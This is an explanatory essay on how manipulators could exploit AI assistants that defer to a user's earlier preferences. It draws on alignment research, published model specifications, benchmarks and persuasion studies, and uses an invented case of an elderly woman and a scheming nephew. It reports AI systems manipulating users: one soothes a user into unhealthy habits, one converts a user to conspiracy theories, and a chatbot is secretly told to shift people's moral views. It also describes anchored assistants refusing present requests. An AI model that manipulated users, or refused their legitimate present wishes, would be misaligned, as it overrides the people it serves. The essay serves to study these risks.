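# How Manipulators Could Exploit AI Assistants That Defer to a Person's Earlier Preferences

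## How an assistant could defer to a person's earlier preferences

An AI assistant is a program, now usually built on a large language model, that answers questions and carries out tasks such as drafting letters, booking travel and, if its user has given it access, paying bills. Developers mostly want the assistant to do what its user wants, but other people can change what the user wants. A fraudster or controlling partner who persuades the user does not need to break into the assistant, because the user will give it the instructions the manipulator wants.

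One proposed defence is for the assistant to give weight to what the person wanted before the manipulation began. Suppose a man spends the spring persuading a woman to sign over her savings. Her assistant could compare the transfer she asks for in June with what she told it in January, which his later flattery or threats cannot change. But a manipulator who understands this arrangement can also exploit it, and the assistant may end up protecting his interests against hers.

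### Changing the person instead of attacking the machine

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, a 2019 post on the AI Alignment Forum, Paul Christiano asked whether people with faithful AI systems could compete with AI systems that have alien goals. If humans control 99% of the world's resources, can they expect to keep about 99% of the influence over the long-run future by matching whatever strategy their rivals use? He described eleven ways this might fail.

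An AI that wants to do what a particular human wants needs that human alive, and because humans are physically fragile, an enemy can exploit that need. An AI that only wants paperclips doesn't depend on a human in this way. Christiano then extended the point from bodies to minds, under the heading "Persuasion as fragility". If an AI defines its values as "whatever Paul wants", an adversary can leave Paul unharmed and try to change what he wants instead, and the adversary gains more from persuading him the more faithfully the AI serves him.

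Christiano's own remedy was for people to isolate themselves, talking with others only under tightly controlled conditions. He thought this would work but doubted that anyone would accept it, since most people would rather avoid physical dangers than avoid one another. He also noted that it is easier to talk people into some values than others, which gives those who hold these values an advantage that their opponents cannot copy.

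This argument rests on the structure of the situation, and no experiment supports it. Christiano had in mind a contest over the far future, but the argument doesn't depend on that scale. It applies equally well to a persuasive visitor who is after the money in a pensioner's bank account.

This depends on what "wants" means. In the discussion below the post, Christiano explained that by a preference he usually means what a person would want after some idealised process of reflection. An assistant that served those preferences would be harder to hijack, because a passing change of heart would not alter its target. But somebody has to work out what the person would conclude after reflecting. Wei Dai, a frequent critic of Christiano's proposals, replied that an AI might learn the wrong way to reflect, or start from a mistaken picture of the user's mind. An earlier preference is a less ambitious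 substitute, but the person actually expressed it, so the assistant can look it up.

### The vocabulary of the defence

The *principal* is the person the assistant should serve. The *anchor* is the set of earlier preferences that the assistant gives authority over the principal's later requests. Every anchor has a *reference point*, the moment the assistant takes those preferences from, and a *preference record*, the stored data it uses to determine what the principal wanted. The assistant, or anyone else, makes an *invocation* by citing an earlier preference as a reason to refuse or delay the principal's current request.

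A person's preferences may change after the reference point through *capture* or a *genuine change of mind*. Capture is a change that a manipulator brought about in his own interest, while a genuine change of mind comes from the person's own experience, reasons or growth. The anchor is meant to resist capture and should give way to a genuine change of mind, but the person can make the same request in the same words in either case.

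Anchors also differ in strength. With a weak anchor, the assistant reminds the principal of the earlier preference ("in January you said these savings were for your care") and then does as the principal asks. With a stronger one, the assistant delays acting or requires a second check. With the strongest, it refuses until some condition is met, whatever the principal now says. Stronger anchors protect the principal more, but they also do more harm if they are wrong.

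### Alice and the fast food

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives an everyday example of the problem. Alice, who has health issues, asks her AI assistant to help her be healthier and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard those instructions and help her order fast food.

There is a good case for holding Alice to her first request. She foresaw the second request and gave the instruction for that occasion. If the assistant drops the instruction the first time she asks, the instruction has no effect. Her reason was also serious, and nothing in the example indicates that her health has improved.

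The case for the second request is about as good. The Alice who wants a burger is an adult deciding what to eat, and if the assistant refuses, she has to live with the rule, while the earlier Alice no longer does. She also knows everything the earlier Alice knew, plus what has happened since. Perhaps her doctor has given her the all-clear, or she has learned from three months of steamed vegetables that the rule makes her miserable.

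Asking Alice afterwards whether she is content does not settle the matter, as Carroll and colleagues show with a second version of the story. In this version, training has rewarded the assistant for Alice's future satisfaction, and it finds that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than nagging her about vegetables. So it soothes her, she goes on eating badly, and in the end she is truly satisfied and endorses what it did. The Alice who made the first request might find the outcome horrifying and call it manipulation. Relying on the later Alice's judgment would excuse any manipulation that wins her endorsement, but the earlier Alice is not a reliable judge either, since she may condemn changes that her later self had excellent reasons to make.

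The right choice depends on how the change came about, and neither request contains that information. A person might say "ignore what I said before" after a doctor's all-clear or after a relentless advertising campaign. Carroll and colleagues then built a formal model of changing preferences and used it to compare eight rules, all of which either encouraged undesirable influence or were too cautious to be practical. They were still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without any theory of whose preferences count.

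### What today's assistants do

AI assistants already store information that could anchor them to a person's earlier preferences. *ChatGPT, Gemini, and Claude quietly get worse over time* (Grush, 2026) reports that all three assistants retain details from earlier conversations and tailor later ones to the user's preferences. However, the published rules of two large developers clearly lean towards following a person's present request over a stored preference.

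OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. The revision of 29 October 2026, introduced in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, lists faithfulness to human intent among five core values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) noted a new subsection on how memories and past conversations should inform a model's understanding of what people want. According to the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the model should adjust to a user's history without letting it override the details of a request.

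Mowshowitz also quoted a closely related passage about a user who might, on reflection, regret sending an angry email. The model may raise that possibility and help the user think, but it must not treat its prediction of what the user might eventually decide as a decision already made. A defender of anchoring could answer that Alice's first request was an actual decision, not a prediction. That is a fair reply to this passage, but it does not overcome the guidance on history. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives respect for human autonomy and intellectual freedom as the general reason for having models follow instructions.

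Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the equivalent document for the Claude models, uses "principals" more broadly than the definition above, to cover Anthropic itself and businesses that build on its models as well as users. It recognises the user's right to make decisions within their own life. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude thinks unwise, Claude can voice its concerns but should then try to fix it the user's way. Anthropic also asks Claude to weigh the user's long-term flourishing and not to assume too much about what the user "really" wants. An earlier wish sometimes counts, but it has a weak influence at most. For instance, if someone has said they want to improve their own skills, Claude has a reason to be warier of doing all the work for them.

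Strong anchoring is still a proposal. Neither company tells its models to refuse a clear present request because it conflicts with a stored preference, and no major assistant is known to offer such a feature. These documents describe intended behaviour, though, and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI concedes its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

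Existing assistants sometimes hold people to old preferences by accident. In *Your AI Is Still Obeying a Rule You Forgot*, Illingworth (2026) describes telling an AI research tool to fetch only peer-reviewed work. Much of the best material in the field then began to appear as preprints and company papers, and the tool left it out for months. No error message appeared, and the only symptom was the missing material.

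Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) measured something similar on a larger scale in *HorizonBench*. They generated six months of conversation for each of 360 simulated users, whose preferences changed after life events. The users mentioned these events without stating their new preferences. One user, for example, likes Socratic discussion until she becomes a chief executive, and then wants direct answers. Each test question offered five possible replies, and when a preference had changed, one of the four wrong replies fitted the old preference. When the models got these questions wrong, all 25 chose the outdated reply more than 25% of the time, the rate expected if errors were spread evenly across the wrong replies. The best model answered only 52.8% of the test questions correctly. Scores would be higher in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only questions that five models had got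 wrong without seeing the history, but this selection less easily explains why the models favoured the outdated reply.

For two of the newest models, adding one sentence that stated the change raised accuracy by 11 to 22 points. Explicit updates do not always work on small models. In *When Context Changes* (2026), the small open model Qwen2.5-7B still gave a user's old learning style in 14.8% of cases, and in 36.7% when a remark that plainly labelled the old choice as out of date appeared closer to the question. GPT-4o never made this error. On this evidence, accidental anchoring to old preferences comes mostly from failing to detect a change, and it weakens once the user announces one. A deliberate anchor would have to hold even when the user explicitly asks for something else.

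Li and colleagues also collected data from real people that bear on how quickly an anchor becomes outdated. For 13 weeks, 160 participants rated preferences that they thought a planned experience might affect, once before the experience and again two weeks later. After 17.5% of 470 experiences, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Because participants picked preferences they expected to be affected, the figure overstates how often preferences in general shift. Still, these changes occurred within a few weeks, with no suggestion of manipulation.

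### Rosa's instruction

An invented case shows where the defence can fail. Rosa is 71 and lives on a pension and her savings. Her nephew wants the savings. Today she tells her assistant that the money is for her own care, that whatever remains should go to her two daughters, and that it should check any transfer above $5,000 against these wishes before sending it.

The defence works in the simplest version. The nephew turns up next year, wins Rosa's trust and persuades her to send him $60,000 for a business. An assistant that served only her present wishes would send the money. The deferring assistant finds that this conflicts with her earlier preference, reminds her of what she said, and holds the payment while she thinks about it or talks to her daughters.

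That success depended on the timing of the commitment, its content, the record of it, and how that record was used. Any one of these can go wrong even if the other three do not.

It matters when Rosa states her wishes, because someone may already be influencing her. If her nephew moved in last winter and has been manipulating her ever since, an assistant that defers to the wishes she states today will preserve what he taught her to want. An earlier statement is reliable evidence of her own wishes only if she made it before his influence began.

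Rosa might also freely commit to something harmful. The nephew could suggest that, for her own peace of mind, she promise him a monthly sum and tell the assistant to disregard any later second thoughts. This would be a *precommitment*, a choice made now to restrict one's later choices. In its strongest form, which philosophers and lawyers call a Ulysses contract, someone else agrees to hold the person to it. The assistant would then be enforcing a harmful promise, even though Rosa's wish is authentic and correctly dated.

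The assistant consults a stored text record and has no direct access to what Rosa meant in January. That record can be wrong even if no one meant harm. In one case from *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026), an assistant had suggested preferring audiobooks read by their authors, and the user never took up the suggestion. It was recorded as the user's preference anyway, and when the user wanted another audiobook, all four AI agents in the test followed it without asking. A nephew with ten minutes alone with Rosa's phone could deliberately add a more harmful false preference, and Rosa might never find out. In *Remembered as Brief* (2026), when a user's stored preference was in force, models failed to flag 78 to 96% of their omissions of critical information.

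Finally, someone has to apply the earlier preference to a later decision, and a manipulator can misuse even an accurate record of a preference that Rosa formed freely and sensibly. Two years later, she may decide for her own reasons to spend $40,000 on a flat near an old friend, far from her nephew. Without forging anything, he can quote her earlier words to her and her assistant and say that the flat is not what she wanted when she was thinking clearly.

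## Influencing a person before their preferences are recorded

Suppose Rosa's nephew moves in during the winter and persuades her that her daughters only ring when they want money. When she sets up her assistant in the spring, she tells it that he should look after her savings. In the autumn she realizes he misled her and asks the assistant to remove his access. An assistant that defers to the preference she recorded in the spring cannot distinguish this request from one that a new manipulator has talked her into.

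### A model of a person whose preferences change

Carroll and colleagues make the problem precise with a formal model called the dynamic-reward Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process describes a situation as a series of steps in which the world is in some state *s*, the AI system takes an action *a*, and the world moves to a new state with some probability. A fixed reward function *R* scores how good each step was, and the system looks for the policy (a rule for choosing actions) with the highest expected total reward.

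Carroll and colleagues add a variable θ for the person's "cognitive state", which includes their preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else in their head that affects how they would rate an action. This state can change from step to step, partly because of what the system does. Each value of θ has its own reward function, so the same person may rate an action highly in one state and terribly in another. The system therefore has no single total reward to maximise until its designers decide which states' ratings count.

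An anchor corresponds to what they call the initial-reward objective. It rates every step, however late, by the state θ₀ that the person was in at the start:

$$U = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_0}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

Here *H* is the number of steps. The reward function does not include the person's later states, so nothing they come to want affects how the system rates an action.

Their main example is Bob. At each step the system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which makes him a conspiracy theorist at the next step, or leave him alone, which returns him to his natural state. In his natural state Bob rates being left alone at 10 and being shown conspiracy theories at −100, even for times when he might have become a believer. Once influenced, he rates being left alone at −100 and being shown more at 100. Over six steps the totals are:

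| Whose ratings count | Bob at the start | Total if the system leaves him alone | Total if it always shows him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is at each step | natural | 60 | 400 |
| Bob as he was at the start | natural | 60 | −600 |
| Bob as he was at the start | influenced | −600 | 600 |

The top row shows why one might want to anchor the system to Bob's initial ratings. If his current ratings count, the system loses 100 on the first step but gains 100 on each of the next five, so it converts him. If his initial ratings count and he starts in his natural state, the system leaves him alone, as he would want.

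When Bob starts out influenced, the same rule makes the system keep showing him conspiracy theories. In this model he would recover if left alone for a single step, so the anchored system keeps him a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues also consider a Bob who recovers by chance. He now rates being shown another conspiracy theory at −100, but the system still uses his initial rating of 100, so it shows him one and he relapses. They call this "reward lock-in".

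A rule that uses only a person's ratings and how they change cannot work out which starting states are captured. Carroll and colleagues show this with Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone while an AI personal trainer decides whether to nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want nudges when she is tired, but she does when she is energised. Her ratings and the way they change are identical to Bob's, so the rule must treat the two cases alike, even though many people would say the trainer should listen to the energised Diana.

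An anchor that only refuses requests is milder than Bob's system, because it isn't designed to persuade anyone. But if the assistant refuses to remove the nephew's access in the autumn, he keeps it, along with a reason to stay close to Rosa and keep influencing her. Even an anchor that only issues reminders would repeat to her, in her own words, what he taught her to think. This is an inference from the model, which Carroll and colleagues illustrated with toy examples but did not test on people.

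### Asking again later

The assistant could periodically ask for the person's preferences again. Carroll and colleagues doubt that this would be enough, because someone who is still influenced may repeat that they want to stay as they are. In an appendix, they consider a system that checks Bob's preferences at every step and plans from the latest ones. If Bob has been influenced, he stays that way unless he recovers by chance, after which the system leaves him alone. This is an improvement on relying on a fixed record of his earlier preferences, but asking him again does nothing to help him recover.

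How long the influence lasts also depends on the interval between readings. Suppose Bob has a 5% chance each month of recovering from the influence, and the system pulls him back the following month unless it takes a new reading first. Each reading then has a 5% chance of finding him free of the influence, so he needs 20 readings on average. That takes 20 months with monthly readings and 20 years with yearly ones. An anchor that only refuses requests would do better, because a recovery could last until the next review, but the manipulator could still prepare for the date of that review.

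### How an anchor preserves an influence that would have faded

A lot of influence wears off if nobody renews it. In an illustrative case, a manipulator persuades a woman and then leaves. Each month, if the influence has lasted that long, there is an even chance that it wears off for good. The chance that it survives *n* months is (1/2)ⁿ, which is 50% after one month, 25% after two and about 1.6% after six. If she makes one decision at the end of each month, on average she makes only one while still influenced, because 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1.

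Now suppose the assistant records her preferences at the end of the first month and holds her to them for five years. There is a 50% chance that the influence is still present when they are recorded. If it is, it governs all sixty monthly decisions, even if she later changes her mind. The average number of decisions it governs therefore rises from one to thirty.

Waiting helps a great deal in this example if the manipulator has stopped. When the assistant records her preferences after six months instead, the average falls to just under two. But if he is still active and knows when the assistant will take the record, he can visit the day before, and the delay achieves nothing. With an anchor, he needs to control only that moment, rather than keep up his influence through every decision he cares about, perhaps for years, while her family visits and her own doubts grow.

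The calculation leaves out the anchor's benefit to her in the other half of cases, when the influence has gone by the recording date. The assistant then holds her to her own wishes for five years and protects her from the next manipulator. So whether the anchor helps depends on whether she is more likely to be under someone's influence on the recording day or later. For an elderly person who sets up an assistant because a helpful relative suggested it, the recording day may well be more dangerous.

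### How long persuasion by AI lasts

A manipulator might not need long to influence someone before their preferences are recorded. In *New circumstances, new values?*, the AI safety researcher Armstrong (2017) asked whether there is anything wrong with a pleasant ten-minute conversation with someone we disagree with. Intuitively there isn't, although most people object to brainwashing. Armstrong worried that for a capable enough AI, such a conversation and brainwashing could be the same thing. He thought that no human could rewrite most people's goals in ten minutes but that an AI might well manage it. He pointed out that people have fallen in love in less time.

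People approve of short conversations partly because they assume they know what effects such conversations have. Armstrong concluded that it would not be enough to rely on people's choices, their stated wants, or what they say about how their wants should be formed. If an assistant asked Rosa on the recording day whether anyone had been pressuring her, she would honestly say no, because she remembers only a nice chat.

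Recent experiments have tested much weaker kinds of influence. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), UK adults talked for an average of nine minutes with AI models that tried to change their minds on a political issue. One month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained, so the effect had faded slightly faster than in the illustrative calculation.

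Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran the longest follow-up in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They compared AI models with human persuaders, including champion debaters and professional canvassers, and contacted participants again 5 to 10 months after the conversation (median 10). Among those who replied, talking to an AI had at first moved agreement with a policy by 12.9 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat on a neutral topic. At the follow-up, 1.9 points remained (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), or about 14% of the original effect. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. In a separate experiment, the AI also raised donations to a charity, but that effect was undetectable about four and a half months later.

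Halving every month would leave only 0.1% of the effect after ten months, so the illustrative calculation overstates how much the effect fades in the long run. Together, the two studies suggest that the effect drops steeply in the first month and fades much more slowly afterwards, but the comparison is rough because they used different models and issues. On these figures, an assistant that waited a few months before recording anything would avoid most of the effect of a single conversation, but waiting longer would help less than the calculation implies. The figures are also averages, so if 14% of the effect remains, everyone may have kept a little of it, or a few people may have kept all of it. In the second case, an anchor would hold those few people to the whole change.

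Two smaller studies found no fading over the first two weeks. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people in Hong Kong rated how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale and then discussed them with chatbots. Participants did not know that one chatbot had instructions to push high ratings down and low ratings up. High ratings fell on average from 7.48 to 6.98 after the discussions and to 6.81 two weeks later, while low ratings rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then to 4.67. Ratings of acts that participants had discussed with a neutral chatbot did not change significantly.

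The participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing. Teng and colleagues take this as a sign that the participants did not notice the influence, but the evidence is indirect because people may notice an attempt to persuade them and still like the persuader. The sample was also small, with 47 people at the follow-up and only 26 contributing to the result for low ratings. Extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle on their own, which is the direction the chatbot was pushing them, though Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this drift as the explanation.

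The other study, *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), followed 400 people and concerned a benign influence. A reflective conversation with an AI made participants more intellectually humble than a control group, and the difference was as large after 14 days as it was immediately after the conversation. The evidence is most limited for outright manipulation. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) studied manipulative AI conversations with more than a thousand people but measured their beliefs only immediately afterwards.

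None of this comes close to the brainwashing Armstrong had in mind, but the evidence on his point about detection is less reassuring. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments, participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner told them was false, with a correlation of 0.05. A person who doesn't notice being misled cannot warn the assistant before it records their preferences.

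The persuaders in those experiments were also strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages between people who know each other can be unusually effective, and leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain or compound the effect. Rosa's nephew can renew his influence at breakfast every day all winter, so there is no reason to expect it to fade.

### Looking for an uninfluenced starting point

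If the spring record is suspect, the assistant could use an older one from before the nephew moved in. Where such a record exists, this is the best of the simple remedies, because he cannot go back and influence Rosa's earlier choices. But somebody has to know when his influence began, and he may have been phoning her for a year before he arrived. If Rosa first used the assistant in the spring, it has no earlier record. Older preferences are also more likely to be out of date for innocent reasons. Keeping several dated records would give the assistant more to choose from, but it would still have to work out which one to trust.

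The choice between the preferences depends on why they differ, as with Alice and her fast food. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) concludes the same about moral preferences that shift over time. In ordinary personalisation, nobody makes this choice deliberately. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that a personalised assistant may take the preferences it currently infers as its target. The reference point is then whenever the assistant happened to infer them.

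A person may have no preferences free of outside influence for an assistant to record. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) draws on decades of psychology and economics to argue that people partly construct their preferences while interacting with others, with tools and with whoever is asking. People favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate, and their preferences also vary with whether they choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. Recording a preference therefore also influences it. A nephew who helps Rosa set up the assistant could ask whether she would like him to take the worry of money off her hands, and she might agree even though she would refuse if he asked whether she wanted him to control her savings.

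The remedy can still work in some cases despite this. An anchor has to resist capture, and the influence of Rosa's upbringing, her late husband's opinions and the wording of a form is not capture in the relevant sense. An anchor from before a particular manipulator arrived would be good enough to guard against him. It would not help if someone else had captured her earlier, or if nobody suspected the nephew.

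Instead of looking for an uninfluenced moment in the past, designers could try to estimate what the person would want now if nobody had interfered. *Optimisation in manipulating humans*, a forum post on controlling AI systems, suggests defining human preferences counterfactually to stop an AI from changing people so that they are easier to satisfy, but concedes that it is not clear how to do this. Carroll and colleagues give one definition, the "natural shifts" objective. It rates each step by the state the person would have been in at that step if the system had done nothing throughout:

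$$U = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \sum_{\theta} P(\theta_t = \theta \mid \text{no action}) \, R_{\theta}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

This objective allows for people who change on their own, which the initial-reward objective does not. If left alone, an influenced Bob would return to his natural state after one step, so the influenced Bob's ratings count only for the first step. The best plan is therefore to show him one last conspiracy theory and then leave him alone for good. But if the system makes a new plan at every step, starting from Bob as he is then, each plan begins with another conspiracy theory, and the system never stops showing them. An appendix to the paper confirms that, with this re-planning, the objective keeps an influenced Bob influenced.

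A human manipulator causes a more basic difficulty, because the baseline removes only the system's own influence and counts everything else as natural. Suppose Bob's flatmate, rather than the system, feeds him conspiracy theories every day. Bob then stays influenced even when the system does nothing, so the influenced Bob's ratings count at every step, and a system following this objective will feed him conspiracy theories too. For Rosa, the assistant would have to know that her nephew is the influence to remove, then predict what she would want if he had never moved in. It would be relying on that prediction rather than on anything she had said.

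The forum post also describes a way to detect manipulation without reconstructing the person's original values. An honest process for learning what someone wants should not depend sensitively on the AI's initial aims, so if the person's final values do depend on them, that suggests manipulation. According to the post, however, this test could miss an AI that turns the person into a yes-man. AIs with very different aims would all have a reason to do this, so the final values would look the same in each case. Similarly, the nephew does not need to make Rosa want any particular investment before the recording day, as long as she tells the assistant that she trusts his judgment about money.

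The most cautious remedy is to require agreement among all of Rosa's possible selves. Under the rule that Carroll and colleagues call ParetoUD, the system may follow a policy only if every self the person could become rates it at least as highly as the system doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that it cannot improve for one self without making it worse for another. This works for Bob because his natural self objects to conspiracy theories. The system therefore leaves him alone even if he starts out influenced, and he recovers.

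The drawback is that the system often can't act. It may not nudge Diana, even if she would be glad of it an hour later, because her tired self objects. The rule does allow action if the possible selves disagree only about which improvement is best. In another of the paper's examples, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Every possible Taylor thinks that staying stuck is the worst outcome, so the system may encourage either career. Rosa's possible selves are unlikely to agree in this way. If her nephew could make her resent her daughters, then one of the people she might become objects to giving them anything, and that single objection stops the assistant. He could therefore use the rule to block gifts to her daughters, though not to send himself money.

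Doing nothing is safe for Bob only because no one but the system is influencing him. If Rosa's nephew already lives in her spare room and has the password to her bank account, an assistant that does nothing leaves him in her home with access to her money.

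## Commitments that a manipulator persuades someone to make

Suppose Rosa recorded her wishes for her savings in January, when she hadn't heard from her nephew in years. He is too late to influence those wishes, but he can still persuade her to add a rule about how the assistant should carry them out. If the rule puts him in charge and has the assistant disregard her later objections, the defence she set up will help him control her savings.

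### When an earlier self may bind a later one

Franklin-Hall (2023), in *Binding the Self*, defines a Ulysses contract as one in which a person, A, gets another, B, to agree to make A abide by her earlier intentions when the time comes and to ignore any attempt by A to withdraw that permission. An ordinary instruction, by contrast, lapses when the person who gave it withdraws it. Bell, in *Thwarting the diseased will*, treats these contracts as an unusual kind of advance directive because they aim to thwart wishes the person expects to have, while other directives aim to fulfil them. Psychiatric self-binding directives are the main modern example.

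Franklin-Hall argues that A has authority to enter the contract, and so to let what she said in January outrank what she says in June, only in so far as her earlier will expresses the values she still holds in June better than her later will does. Speaking first or more firmly does not give her that authority by itself.

Ulysses passes this test. He still wants to get home alive when he is tied to the mast and shouting for release, and his order to keep him tied expresses that better than his shouting does. Alice, who asked her assistant to refuse her unhealthy food, passes if she still cares most about her health and is just hungry. If she now thinks the pleasure of eating matters more to her than a few extra years of life, her earlier request no longer has this authority over her.

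### How the nephew gets his rule

Rosa's nephew starts from a fear she has good reason to feel. In March, a caller posing as the bank's fraud department takes $9,000 from her neighbour. Her nephew had nothing to do with the call and doesn't need to exaggerate it.

He then suggests a rule that sounds protective: "Let my nephew approve any transfer above $5,000." In January she told the assistant to check such transfers against her wishes. Now it checks with him instead, though the change looks small. He can refuse the $8,000 she wants to pay a lawyer and approve the $60,000 he has talked her into lending him.

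The next clause reads, "If I ask you to drop this rule, assume a scammer has got to me and keep it." This could help protect her from a real scammer, since a person in the middle of a phone fraud may well tell her bank to ignore its warnings. But the clause also covers every other objection she might later make, including one based on what she has since learned about her nephew. If she tells the assistant that he is stealing from her, it will treat the complaint as a sign that the rule is needed.

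Finally, the manipulator dictates the wording while his target types. She means what she writes. The preference record then contains a message sent from her phone on a calm afternoon, with no mention of his part in it.

Many people ask a relative to review large payments, and most of those relatives are honest. This rule is dangerous because the man who proposed it also profits from it and decides on the exceptions, while the clause disqualifies the person most likely to complain. He didn't have to change what Rosa values to get this rule. Abusive partners and closed groups use written rules in much the same way.

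### Testing the condition on a sincere commitment

By the autumn, Rosa has learned that her nephew is deep in debt, and she asks the assistant to remove him. Her values are the same as they were in January. She made the March rule to protect the money, and her new request protects it better because she now knows more. Under Franklin-Hall's condition, she therefore had no authority in March to bind herself on this point. This is the right result, and it shows why an assistant should consider more than whether someone meant a commitment when she made it.

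However, the assistant can reach that result only if it knows why she is objecting, because if a scammer prompted the request, the March rule would express her values better. The clause forbids the assistant from weighing her reasons, so an assistant that obeys it cannot check whether the clause should bind her.

Pelc (2026), in *Ulysses Unbound*, asks students a version of the same question: how do the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust? Homer's sailors had wax in their ears and could not hear Ulysses' reasons either. But they could see the Sirens' island, so they knew the danger he had described was there.

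The condition helps less if the nephew has also changed Rosa's values and the change has lasted. Suppose he has convinced her that loyalty to him comes before everything, and in the autumn she still mostly believes it. One evening she has doubts and asks the assistant to remove him. If her values are whatever she still holds, the March rule expresses them better than a passing doubt does, and the contract meets the condition. If values that a manipulator planted don't count as hers, the contract doesn't meet it, but then somebody has to work out which values he planted.

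Meeting the condition would not prove that the contract binds her, because Franklin-Hall presents it only as necessary for authority ("only insofar as"). One could add a requirement about how the commitment came about, which courts already consider. In *Thorne v Kennedy* (2017), for example, the High Court of Australia set aside agreements that a bride had signed against her own lawyer's advice.

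### Binding oneself and binding others

The social theorist Jon Elster did much to make Ulysses the standard image of precommitment with his 1979 book *Ulysses and the Sirens*. He narrowed the idea in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), accepting that constitutions, which people often describe as a society binding itself, may really be one group binding another. A majority that expects to lose the next election can write rules that restrict its successors and call this self-restraint.

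Rosa's rule is similar. Her nephew chose the terms, they restrict only her, and he can waive them whenever he likes. But the rule reads as self-binding because it is in the first person and she gave it to the assistant herself.

Some commitments that other people propose deserve trust. In the *Odyssey*, Circe told Ulysses to have his crew tie him to the mast, and to have them tie him tighter if he begged for release. She had earlier turned some of his men into pigs, so he had more reason to be suspicious than Rosa has. But her advice was good, and she gained nothing from his staying tied. The crew needed to get the ship past the Sirens' island as much as he did, and they untied him once it was out of earshot.

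Rosa's rule has no such end point, and the man who enforces it benefits every month it lasts. *Ulysses Contracts* (2002), a dissertation that defends using these contracts in treating mental illness, also finds that modern ones differ from Homer's case in ways that need further justification.

### Lies, threats and ordinary bad choices

If the nephew had told Rosa that her bank requires a second approver, one phone call could have exposed the lie. In the version above, everything he says is true. He doesn't mention his debts, which comes close to deceit, but telling her about them might not have protected her, because she could have seen them as a reason to help him.

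Because he persuaded her, she would say she was glad of his help if someone asked her in private. If he had instead threatened never to speak to her again unless she agreed, she would have known at the time that she didn't want the rule, and she might have admitted it when asked.

Rosa might also, without anyone's prompting, appoint an honest nephew who turns out to be hopeless with money. The assistant could then enforce a rule that costs her just as much. But an honest nephew would probably give up the role if she asked him to, and nobody would have written the terms to stop her from asking.

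It helps to check how much of the rule the fear explains. Fear of phone fraud is a reason to have a second person look at large transfers. A daughter or a solicitor could do that, so the fear doesn't explain why the person must be the nephew, why payments to him should escape the check, or why the rule should stay in force after a complaint about him. Suspicion is more justified the further the terms go beyond what the fear explains, and the more consistently the extra terms favour whoever proposed them. They aren't proof of manipulation, because the nephew may be the only relative who lives nearby.

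### How people misjudge their own commitments

The closest evidence comes from loans, gym memberships and savings accounts, where people misjudge their own self-control. Rosa's mistake is about another person, but these cases still show how much someone can lose by misjudging what she will want later.

Heidhues and Kőszegi (2010), in *Exploiting Naïvete about Self-Control*, modelled a lender who understands a borrower slightly better than she understands herself. She borrows an amount *c*, then repays *q* in the next period and *r* in the one after. When she signs, the loan is worth

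$$c - k(q) - k(r)$$

to her, where *k* is the burden of each repayment. When the first payment falls due, she gives the later one less weight and minimises *k(q)* + β*k(r)*, with β below 1. She knows she will do this, but she thinks her β is a little higher than it is.

The lender offers the borrower a contract with two repayment plans. The first is cheap but requires her to repay everything on the first due date. The second lets her defer part of the repayment at a high cost. She signs because she expects to use the cheap plan, but the lender has set the terms of the second so that she will barely prefer it when repayment is due.

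A worked example shows how large the effect can be. Take *k(x)* = *x*²/2, no interest, a true β of 0.5 and amounts in thousands of dollars:

| Borrower | Borrows | Repays | Value to her at signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows that her β is 0.5 | 2 | 1, then 1 | 1 |
| Thinks it is 0.51: what she expects | 3 | 1.73 at the first date | 1.5 |
| Thinks it is 0.51: what happens | 3 | 1, then 2 | 0.5 |

An error of 0.01 about herself costs the borrower half the value of the loan. The offer looks too good to be true, and Heidhues and Kőszegi compare it to credit cards that offer cash-back bonuses but charge interest on every purchase if the customer carries over a single dollar. The lenders in their model make no profit overall, because competition forces them to lend more on the same deceptive terms.

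This lender's scheme depends on the borrower abandoning her plan, while the nephew gains as long as Rosa's commitment holds. In both cases, the person who writes the contract foresees the signer's later behaviour better than the signer does. The same economists found in *Naïveté-Based Discrimination* (2017) that when a firm knows a customer is naive, it becomes more willing to exploit her mistakes. A nephew who has lived with Rosa for months probably knows her weaknesses better than any bank does.

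Gym records show people making costly errors of this kind. *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (DellaVigna and Malmendier, 2006) followed 7,752 members of three New England clubs for up to four years. Those on a flat fee of more than $70 a month went 4.3 times a month on average and paid over $17 a visit, when a ten-visit pass would have cost them $10 a visit. They lost about $600 each over the whole membership. Members predicted 9.5 visits a month, but actual attendance was 4.17. Quartz's *The surefire way to motivate yourself to go to the gym* describes a later trial in which 836 new members expected to go three times a week but were going about once a week after eight weeks.

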